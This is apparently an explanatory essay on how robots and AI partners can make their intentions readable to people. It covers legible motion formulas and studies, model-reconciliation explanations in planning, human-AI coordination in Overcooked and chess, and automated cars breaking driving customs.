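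Utilitarians can't dismiss this, because a broken hip is a consequence. A sound standard has to count the effects of surprising people, so the best action will sometimes be one they can understand. Often the robot can warn people instead of changing its choice. EthEl could take a few seconds to say that it was going for a nurse and would be back with the water. When there is no time for a warning, the robot may have to choose between the action that would be best if nobody reacted to it and a second-best one that people expect.

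A robot can take people's expectations into account in this way without letting them decide what is right. The man's belief about what EthEl will do matters because he will act on it, and that belief can change. Once he learns that EthEl always puts distress first, he can stay in his chair when the robot turns round.

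## What readable movement costs and gains

EthEl, the imaginary care robot, would need a few seconds to tell a resident why it was leaving with his water. A robot can also make its goal clear by how it moves, but it usually has to take a longer path to do so. The extra distance is worthwhile only if people understand the robot sooner and can make good use of the time they gain.

### How an observer weighs the goals

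In the model that Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2013, an observer weighs each possible goal by how efficient the path so far would be as a way of reaching it. Dragan and Srinivasa write her belief in a goal $G$ as

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G).$$

- $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path she has seen, from the start $S$ to the hand's present position $Q$.
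- $C$ is the cost of a path by the standard she expects the robot to follow, such as its length.
- $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost from the start.
- $P(G)$ is how likely she thought $G$ was before the robot moved.
- $Z$ scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction compares the lowest-cost path to $G$ through $Q$ with the lowest-cost path to $G$ overall. It is small when going through $Q$ adds a lot to the cost of reaching $G$. The exponentials come from assuming that the observer considers high-cost paths possible, but exponentially less likely as their cost rises.

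A complete path $\xi$ then gets two scores. Its predictability is

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp\left(-C[\xi]\right),$$

which is highest for the cheapest path. Its legibility is the observer's average belief in the true goal $G^*$ during the movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the hand's position at time $t$, and $f(t)$ is a weight that makes early moments count more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

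The two scores can conflict because predictability depends only on how efficient the path is, while legibility also depends on what else the robot might be reaching for.

Predictability and legibility do not conflict when an efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with a destination at each end. A robot that drives straight towards one end is both predictable and legible.

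### A straight reach and a bent one

An invented example shows the size of the trade-off. A robot's hand starts at (0, 0) on a table, with coordinates in metres, and moves to a glass at (0.3, 1). A cup stands at (−0.3, 1). The cost function is path length times 10, and the observer at first thinks the hand is equally likely to be going to the cup or the glass.

On the straight path, the hand passes through (0.15, 0.5). The glass is then 0.522 metres away and the cup 0.673 metres. Both were equally far from the start, so the terms for the start cancel out, as does the cost of the path so far. Only the remaining costs matter:

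$$P(\text{glass}) = \frac{e^{-5.22}}{e^{-5.22} + e^{-6.73}} \approx 0.82.$$

If the hand instead swings out through (0.35, 0.5), it is then 0.502 metres from the glass and 0.820 metres from the cup, and the observer's belief that it is reaching for the glass rises to about 96%. The path is about 7% longer. Some of the gain arises because the hand has travelled further by the time it is halfway up the table; after 0.52 metres, the distance travelled on the straight path, the observer's belief would be about 93%.

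The table below also includes a much wider swing. The legibility scores are calculated for a hand moving at constant speed, with time measured as a share of each path's duration.

| Path to the glass | Length | Belief in the glass halfway up the table | Legibility score | Predictability, compared with the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.04 m | 82% | 0.70 | 100% |
| Through (0.35, 0.5) | 1.11 m | 96% | 0.78 | 50% |
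| Through (0.8, 0.5) | 1.65 m | 99% | 0.87 | 0.2% |

The widest path has the best legibility score even though it is 58% longer than the straight one. The length of the path so far is the same whichever goal the observer considers, so it cancels out when she infers the robot's goal. A robot that maximised this score without a limit would keep widening its detours for smaller and smaller gains.

### What people saw in the videos

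Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person moving towards one of two objects that were close together. Each of the three had two paths, one that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible path. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5.

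Both differences fit the model but were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. People did not find HERB's supposedly predictable path more predictable. The article reports that the prediction held for the human, but the printed p-value of 0.28 is not significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.

HERB's two paths had similar scores to begin with, 0.54 and 0.42 for predictability and 0.63 and 0.67 for legibility. The researchers found a more troubling explanation when they asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. All five imagined different paths or gave different reasons for them. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, another thought HERB could move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support.

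The formula needs a cost $C$ that matches the observer's expectations, and for HERB no single cost matched everyone's expectations. This problem is worse for the robots people will actually meet, whose arms may bend in unfamiliar ways, than for a dot, which most people expect to move in a straight line.

### When exaggeration becomes puzzling

People can also stop believing that the robot is heading for any of the goals they had in mind. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore put a ceiling $\beta$ on the cost of a path:

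$$C[\xi] \le \beta.$$

They call the paths below this ceiling a *trust region*, because the model of the observer is reliable only there. In the cup-and-glass example, a ceiling of 12 would allow the modest bend, which has a cost of 11.1, and rule out the wide one, which has a cost of 16.5.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested where exaggeration stops helping by showing people a dot moving under one of seven limits on exaggeration. The lowest limit allowed only the predictable path, and the highest was 320. Across the 297 responses they analysed, the effect was larger than before, with the limit accounting for about 20% of the variation. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, although they had expected it to.

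At the highest ceiling, most people named the goal almost at once but the others waited until the end, a change in responses that the averages did not show. The researchers therefore showed 90 other people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with a ceiling of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the one with a ceiling of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal.

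The formula can't represent that suspicion because its probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed goals. If it also included "the robot is broken or doing something else", a long detour would make that possibility more likely, and the cost of the path so far would no longer cancel out. The ceiling is simpler, but somebody has to choose its value, and a value of 40 means little outside that experiment because it depends on the distances and on how the researchers measured cost.

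### Making tea with a robot

People who watch a video have nothing to do with the time they save. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant did the task with three types of movement:

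- *functional* movement, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and which could twist about on the way;
- predictable movement, which went efficiently to the cup;
- legible movement, which swung away from the other cup.

For an order in which the two possible cups stood close together, participants recognised the right cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups stood further apart, there was no difference, since a direct reach was already clear enough.

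Functional movement was much worse than either. It misled some participants until just before the robot reached the cup, and one thought the robot had tricked her. The gap may be larger than in ordinary use because the researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths. Still, much of the benefit came from replacing erratic movement with efficient movement, which need not slow the robot.

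In the tea study, the time from the robot's first movement until the last ingredient touched the tray was slightly shorter with legible than with predictable movement, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27). The researchers gave all three movements the same duration, so the robot's own part took no longer with legible movement. The study therefore doesn't establish either part of what some writers on robotics report, that people and robots finish shared tasks sooner with legible movement even when the robot's own part takes longer.

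Fifteen of the 18 participants had a shorter total time with legible movement, so there may be a real gain that the study was too small to confirm. Some participants lost part of their head start by hesitating and looking back at the robot to check their guess.

The total also stopped when the participant finished, not when the team did. The robot generally took longer to do its part, and an order needs both the cup and the ingredients. When the robot was slower, a participant who finished sooner would only have waited longer for the cup.

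### Whose time counts

A simple calculation shows when a slower robot can make a faster team. Let the robot need $R$ seconds for its part. The person needs $c$ seconds to recognise the goal and then $a$ seconds for her own part. If they work side by side, the team finishes after

$$\max(R,\; c + a)$$

seconds. In an invented case, a direct reach takes the robot 6 seconds, the person recognises the goal after 3 and then needs 5 for the ingredients. The order is ready after 8 seconds. A legible reach that is 7% longer takes 6.4 seconds, and if she recognises the goal after 2 seconds, the order is ready after 7. The robot has lost 0.4 seconds and the team has gained 1.

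If she needs only 2 seconds for the ingredients, she always finishes before the robot, and the legible reach makes the order take 6.4 seconds instead of 6. Legible movement therefore speeds up a team when the person is the slower partner and can't start until she knows the robot's goal. It slows the team down when she is waiting for the robot anyway or already knows what it will fetch.

A manager who looked only at finishing times might then choose the direct reach, but the person may benefit from knowing the goal. One participant, slowed by the functional movement, called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up with the robot. People might accept a delay of less than half a second to avoid that kind of pressure.

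Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible movement overall. But the participants as a group did not rate it significantly higher than the predictable movement for trust, fluency or comfort, and they felt equally safe with both. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible movement did increase people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. The benefits may depend on which movement it is compared with, because a robot that already moves efficiently leaves less room for improvement than one whose arm twists about.

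The participants also tended to rate the legible movement as the one they had expected, and some called the direct reach inefficient. The researchers suspected that people mistook ease of working with the robot for predictability. They asked 16 other people, who had no task, which movement matched their expectations, and about 70% chose the direct one. People who rate a robot's predictability in a questionnaire after a shared task may therefore be rating how convenient its movement was.

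### Crowded tables and poor views

Exaggeration works best when there are two possible goals. Suppose someone puts a jug at (0, 1), between the cup and the glass in the invented example, and the robot goes for the jug. Halfway along the straight path, the formula gives the jug a probability of only about 42%, with 29% each for the cup and the glass. Bending the path 10 centimetres to the right lowers the jug to 39% and makes the glass the most likely goal, at 45%.

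Dragan and Srinivasa note that when a robot reaches for a goal between other possible goals, the most legible path is the predictable one, since any exaggeration would suggest one of the others. The robot would need another signal to make its goal clearer, such as a glance, a light or a word.

Short distances also make a reach harder to read. If everything on the original table were half as far away, then at the midpoint of a straight reach the observer would give the glass a 68% probability of being the goal, instead of 82%. Obstacles add a different risk. Dragan and Srinivasa's method can move the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect, because passing on that side separates the two goals. A designer might accept this next to a vase but should hardly allow it next to somebody's head.

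People also see the same path differently from different places. Someone sitting to the right of the table, with her eyes level with its surface, would hardly notice the hand swinging towards her. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a remedy that projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view and computes legibility from what she would see. The planner in *Legibot* (2024) adjusts a service robot's path so that the person waiting for a delivery can see the robot better.

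With several onlookers, a path that is clear to one may mislead another. *Through the Clutter* (2024) reports that Faria and colleagues looked for the best compromise for the whole group. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, consider observers who each see only part of the route. When all of them are cooperative, their method scores the visible part of the path for each observer and maximises the weighted sum:

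$$\sum_o M_o \times \text{Legibility}(\nu_o).$$

Here $\nu_o$ is the part of the path that observer $o$ can see, and $M_o$ is the weight she gets.

Adding up how easily each diner can follow the robot has the same weakness as adding up a companion robot's rewards. The total may still be high when five diners can follow the robot easily but a sixth can't see it coming. This does little harm if the diners are only waiting for food, but if the robot might run into the sixth diner, the designer should make sure that even the worst-placed person gets enough warning.

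### Which side will it pass?

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can see which end it is heading for, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a 2-metre-wide laboratory hallway, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. Each participant met the robot under five control methods.

For each encounter, the researchers later calculated how early the walker and the robot had settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart, counting back from the moment they were closest. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

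| What the robot's movement signalled | Safe courses settled before closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the walker | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

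Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. The robot stuck to the middle of the hallway, and participants complained that it ignored where they were. All three methods that signalled a side settled the encounter earlier, and people accelerated less abruptly when they walked past those robots. Still, when participants were asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, their answers did not differ significantly between the methods.

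It's hard to say how much of the benefit came from signalling, because a robot that shows early which side it will take also gets out of the way early. In most encounters, the robot and the person passed on the same customary side. The robot that chose its side at random broke this custom about half the time and still did better than the one that signalled nothing, which suggests that the benefit didn't come merely from following a social norm. But the random robot also did more to avoid the person. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a robot that moved aside equally far without showing its side early.

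Pedestrians are often distracted, too. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing the costs in the observer's calculation by a number $\lambda$, which rises as her attention falls. On the invented table, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability she assigns to the glass from 82% to 68% on the straight path and from 96% to 83% on the modestly bent one. So a distracted observer of the bent path would be about as sure as an attentive observer of the straight one.

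In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. With the two adaptive methods, they and the robot settled on safe courses 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before they were closest to each other, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot signalled nothing. But they rated the three robots about equally. People may therefore benefit from readable movement without noticing, and a company that relied on customer ratings could wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

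### Robots with learned controllers

Many newer robots get their movements from a neural network trained on examples, rather than by minimising a cost function that an engineer wrote. One common type is a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a movement like those in its training data. If the people who recorded the examples reached straight for things, the robot will too, however ambiguous that looks.

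According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), recent diffusion models can vary a movement continuously from ambiguous to distinct, whereas earlier planners produced one best path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still measures legibility by how confident an observer is of the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement with extra weight for early moments. A model trained to raise this score could therefore learn to make the same excessive detours as the older planners unless its designers limit them.

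The amount of exaggeration should also depend on the scene. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and requiring someone to set the strength of the effect by hand. With one fixed setting, a robot might take a needlessly wide path to a glass that stands alone and not swing wide enough when reaching for one beside a cup.

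Engineers don't know what people expect, as the work with HERB showed, and learning could help with this. *SLOT-V* points out that earlier researchers wrote their models of the observer by hand, and it uses supervised learning to obtain one from data instead. How well this works depends on where the data come from. If a formula supplies the labels, the network will learn the model of the observer built into that formula, which may still differ from what people expect.

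In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot and the robot helps, so the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that the robot's movement should show which goal it has inferred for the user, and that the amount of control it takes should show how confident it is. Suppose a woman is steering a robot arm towards her glass with a joystick, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants a cup. If the arm bends early and clearly towards the cup, she can correct it at once. If it takes a path that would suit either object, she may not notice the mistake until it is about to grip the cup.

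## When people expect a worse plan

When a robot plans a whole job, the best plan may depend on facts that the people nearby don't have. Suppose a hospital robot has to take laundry to the basement. The porter thinks the service lift is still broken, so he expects the robot to use the ramp at the far end of the building. But an engineer repaired the lift overnight, and the robot has this information. If it turns towards the lift, the porter will think it has made a mistake, although its plan is better than his.

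Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has studied two ways to handle this. The robot can follow the plan the porter expects, or it can tell him about the repair and take the lift. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call the second option *model reconciliation*, in which the robot looks for changes to the person's beliefs that would make its plan seem best to him. They contrast this with a "soliloquy", in which a machine justifies its plan using only its own model of the task. Telling the porter that the lift saves four minutes would be a soliloquy, because he thinks the lift doesn't work.

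### The price of an explanation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options in one calculation. The robot chooses a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ that together minimise

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \left(C(\pi) - C^*\right).$$

- $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the length of the explanation, counted in facts.
- $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan by the robot's own measure, and $C^*$ is the cost of its best plan.
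- $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer sets.

The robot must also be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one according to what the person believes after hearing the explanation.

In the invented hospital, the lift route takes 10 minutes, the ramp takes 14, and the repair counts as one fact. If the robot takes the ramp and says nothing, the total is $0 + 4\alpha$. If it mentions the repair and takes the lift, the total is $1 + 0 = 1$. The totals are equal when $\alpha = 0.25$, so the robot silently takes the ramp below that weight, and explains the repair and takes the lift above it. Taking the lift silently would score 0, but the constraint rules it out because the porter would still think the ramp was best.

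The weight sets how much explaining a robot will do to avoid a worse plan. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot in a collapsed building, whose radio link may be too poor for long messages. Its designer would choose a low weight. The weight could be much higher for a robot that can say one sentence as it passes the porter.

The formula treats each job separately, so it understates the time lost by conforming. If the robot takes laundry down 20 times and the porter would remember an explanation, conforming silently adds 80 minutes in total, while explaining means telling him one fact. The break-even weight then falls from 0.25 to 0.0125. Conforming also leaves him believing that the lift is broken, which could matter if he needs to move a patient.

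### A route through the rubble

Sometimes the robot can't do what people expect. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated their method with a search robot in a damaged building. The robot's commander had a map from before the disaster and expected it to take a route that was now blocked by rubble. The robot could clear rubble from another passage, which was slow but required reporting only one change to the map, or it could take its best route, through a gap left by a collapsed wall, and report three. The robot therefore had to explain something even with $\alpha$ at zero.

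They then had 27 people play the commander. Each participant saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The robot followed its own best plan, the plan that looked best on the participant's map, or a compromise between the two.

| Plan | Average facts to explain | Average cost to the robot |
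|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

With these averages, the formula would give the expected plan for weights below about 0.13, the compromise for weights from there to 0.5, and the robot's best plan for weights above 0.5. These cutoffs are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

The compromise shortened the explanation, but participants asked for one about as often as they did with the robot's best plan, because both plans looked wrong on their maps. They asked much less often about the expected plan, though still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests about the expected plan partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to people being imperfect planners. A person with an accurate map can still fail to see which route is shortest, so supplying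 the missing facts may not be enough.

### What the person believes and wants

The calculation depends on what the person believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method takes those beliefs as given. In a hospital, the porter may not have heard about the lift, even though the nurse beside him has. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that keeps separate expectations for each user. It could explain a trip to the kitchen to someone who doesn't know why it is going there, and say nothing to the person who told it to clean the kitchen.

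Counting facts is also a crude way to measure an explanation. Several explanations may tie for shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Finding the best combination of facts can also be slow. On one of Chakraborti's test problems, about a robot mixing cocktails, the search took 19 seconds when the robot's and the person's models differed in two respects and about an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

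Newer systems use foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to put explanations into words. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports accurate explanations of unexpected behaviour, as long as the robot's internal models contain terms that make sense in English. It leaves for later the harder problems of explaining why a plan is the best one and handling cases where the person and the robot have different goals.

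Different goals are the more serious problem, because a plan is "worse" here only by the robot's own measure. The porter may know that the lift works but expect the robot to use the ramp because the lift opens beside a ward where patients are asleep. His plan is then better, because the robot's measure ignores the sleeping patients, and he has no false belief to correct. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a cooking game. A player who dislikes onions gathers only tomatoes, while a program trained to score well keeps adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soup earns no points.

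### Cooking with an imperfect partner

That game is Overcooked, which researchers have used since 2019 to study how programs work with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. In the original research version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns each of them 20 points. Unlike in the porter's case, the program usually predicts that its human partner will follow a better plan than the person does.

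Many strong game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, practising against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works better against opponents than with partners. In one of its examples, a program plays safe against an opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative version, the program aims for a joint reward of 8, but its partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

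Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of program. The first had learned by self-play, the second by practising within a population of similar programs, and the third by practising with a simple imitation of a human player, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played with one kind of program in five kitchens. The program that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of humans.

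The researchers' informal observations suggest what went wrong with the other two programs. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these programs often acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play program used only the top one, and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one.

These programs did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the programs' habits and worked around them. If so, some of the team's score came from the person adapting to the program.

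### Practice with many partners

Carroll's group had trained a separate program for each kitchen, and suspected that practice in many kitchens might recover much of the loss even without a model of human play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Its program practised in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens with partners of varying skill and habits. These partners had all learned by self-play. The program also learned to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well it had to anticipate what its partner would do.

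Seventy-three people then played with this program and five others in two kitchens that it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than all five, although four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. A program can therefore become a good partner without imitating people or practising with a program that imitates them. Adding human data might still help.

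Programs still seem to coordinate less well with people than with other programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several programs, and the scores were generally lower than when programs played with each other. The paper attributes this to differences in how much experience the people had.

### Chess programs that play like people

Making a machine weaker doesn't necessarily make it more human-like. Online chess platforms have long made their programs beatable by limiting how many moves ahead they look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, report that the weakened programs still don't play like people, because they make different mistakes. Stronger versions of the program Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than weaker versions did.

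The chess program Maia learned to predict human moves from games on the website Lichess. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players in a narrow band of skill. At its best, Maia predicted 52.9% of moves, compared with 46.0% for Leela, a very strong program that learned by self-play, and 41.1% for Stockfish. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing, as strong programs do, made its predictions worse.

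*Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which learned from games played up to July 2025, and suggests that such models could help with tutoring. *Matilda* (2026) builds on Maia-3 and describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

A program that predicts people well might still be a poor partner. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied two forms of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In tag-team chess, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. In the main tests, the weak partner was a version of Maia that imitated players at about the 20th percentile of skill.

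The opposing team was Leela and the same weak Maia. Hamade and colleagues tried three strong partners designed to allow for the weak one, and also tried Maia in the strong role. The scores below count a draw as half a win, so 50% means the teams were equal.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates the weak player's likely moves | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
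| Maia with the ability to look ahead | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Leela, retrained on team games | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The first and third programs had separate versions for the two team games, and their solo scores are for the tag-team versions. Another table in the paper gives slightly different hand-and-brain scores for these two programs.)

All three specially designed partners beat Leela when playing in a team, but lost heavily to it when playing alone. In tag-team games, the first program's own moves reduced its chance of winning by 0.21 percentage points more per move than Leela's did. But its weak partner's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's weak partner, which more than made up for the difference.

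The program did well partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other team, so its success can't all be due to its weak partner understanding it better. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The second figure is more relevant to a care robot, which has no opposing team to trick. The partners were all simulated, and the advantage disappeared when Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength but a different style. A robot that had learned to work with one kind of person might likewise work badly with another.

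### Advice a player can follow

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, applied a similar idea to real players. A strong program recommends the move that would be best if the player went on to play perfectly, which most players won't do. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) likewise concludes that strong programs' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

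Suppose a player's strongest move would win 90% of the time with perfect play, but she would win only 50% of the time with it because the next step is hard to find. A plainer move would win 80% of the time with perfect play and 65% of the time with her playing. Narayanan and colleagues' assistant would choose the plainer move. To estimate such figures, they trained a model on 256 million positions from human games, including the players' ratings in the input.

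They tested the assistant with 20 players and 600 games. Players of low and middling skill did significantly better with its moves than with Stockfish's, and highly skilled players did about equally well with either. The study is small, but it is direct evidence that the best action can depend on who has to continue afterwards. A robot that hands a half-finished job to a person faces the same choice. It might leave the tools where she can find them, even if putting them elsewhere would be quicker for the robot.

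### When copying people copies their errors

*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia's successor, Maia-2, as designed to match human play at a given level, "including mistakes". This is useful in a practice opponent or a tutor that has to anticipate where a student will go wrong, but harmful when the program has to make good decisions itself, which is why Maia did so badly as the strong partner.

Maia copies people by playing the move it rates as most likely, which filters out individual slips but keeps the errors that people share. If six players out of ten find the right move in a position and the other four each make a different mistake, a program that copies the most common choice will play the right move. If six of the ten make the same mistake, the program will make it too. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for several known human biases in Maia's moves and found most of them, though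 Maia avoided moving pieces backwards no more than Leela did.

The same reasoning applies outside games. If most of a hospital's staff lift patients in a way that strains the patients' shoulders, a robot that learns from recordings of the staff will probably do the same. A car that learns from human drivers may also learn to speed.

Carroll's and Narayanan's groups avoided much of this by using the model of human behaviour only to predict what people would do. The program then chose its own actions by their predicted results. This approach still fails when the predictions are poor. In two of Carroll's five kitchens, the model did not match human play well, and the program trained with it had little or no advantage.

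### Alone, together and afterwards

A machine's performance can mean what it achieves alone, what it achieves with a person, or what the person has learned by the end. In chess, Leela is the strongest alone, but Hamade's programs did better in a team with a weak partner. Neither score shows whether a human partner would have improved, because the partner in these games was simulated and couldn't learn.

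A team's score also needs a baseline. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a machine's help improves a person's performance, from *synergy*, in which the team outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, a machine scores 90 alone, and together they score 80. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the machine improved the person's score but would have done better without her. The review therefore recommends measuring the person, the machine and the team where possible.

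Help may improve people's performance while they have it but reduce how much they learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, and then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Still, participants' scores with the AI overstated how well they did without it afterwards.

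People can also learn a great deal from machines. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites a large study of professional Go players, whose decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals have good reason to work out why a program's moves succeed, but someone who only wants the next answer can take it without studying it.

A person also has to learn how to work with the robot itself. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) compares pairs of people playing Overcooked with people who played alongside a program. The human pairs improved from one round to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. The mixed pairs settled on a way of dividing the work, in which people tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the program, but their scores stayed about the same.

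## Automated cars among people

The players in the kitchen and chess studies had agreed to take part, and their mistakes lost them only points. Automated cars encounter whoever is on the street, and they have driven far enough to show whether unexpected behaviour leads to crashes. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its taxis had driven about 221 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of March 2026.

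### When caution breaks the custom

Drivers often rely on custom as well as law. At a four-way stop in the United States, whoever arrives first may go first, but drivers also edge forward to claim their turn. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google test car had once failed to get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept creeping forward. The car was obeying the law, but it didn't edge forward itself, which would have shown the other drivers that it was about to go.

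When the driver's seat is empty, pedestrians also can't follow the custom of making eye contact with the driver or looking for a nod or a wave.

Merging shows how quickly caution adds up. Suppose cars pass the end of a side road at random, on average one every 3 seconds. A driver who needs a gap of $T$ seconds will wait on average

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - \lambda T - 1}{\lambda}$$

seconds for it, where $\lambda$ is the number of passing cars per second, here 1/3. If she accepts a gap of 4 seconds, she waits about 4 seconds. An automated car that insists on 7 seconds waits about 21, and one that insists on 10 waits more than a minute.

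The person most at risk may be the driver behind the automated car. He sees a 5-second gap in traffic, assumes the automated car will take it, and rolls into its bumper while looking for the next gap. The automated car has broken no rule, but it did not pull out when he expected it to.

A machine can also stop altogether when it can't rely on the usual rules. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

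### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

Early crash reports suggested that mistaken expectations were a serious problem. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) examined 12 accidents involving test cars. The automated car was at fault in only one, when it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. In most of the others, the other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covered September 2014 to March 2017 and found that rear-end collisions with the automated car in front were twice as frequent as rear-end collisions among conventional cars.

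Some of that difference may come from uneven reporting. California required companies to report damage of any amount, while people report few minor bumps to the police.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) try to correct for this in a newer comparison, *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. Only about a fifth of the incidents met this standard.

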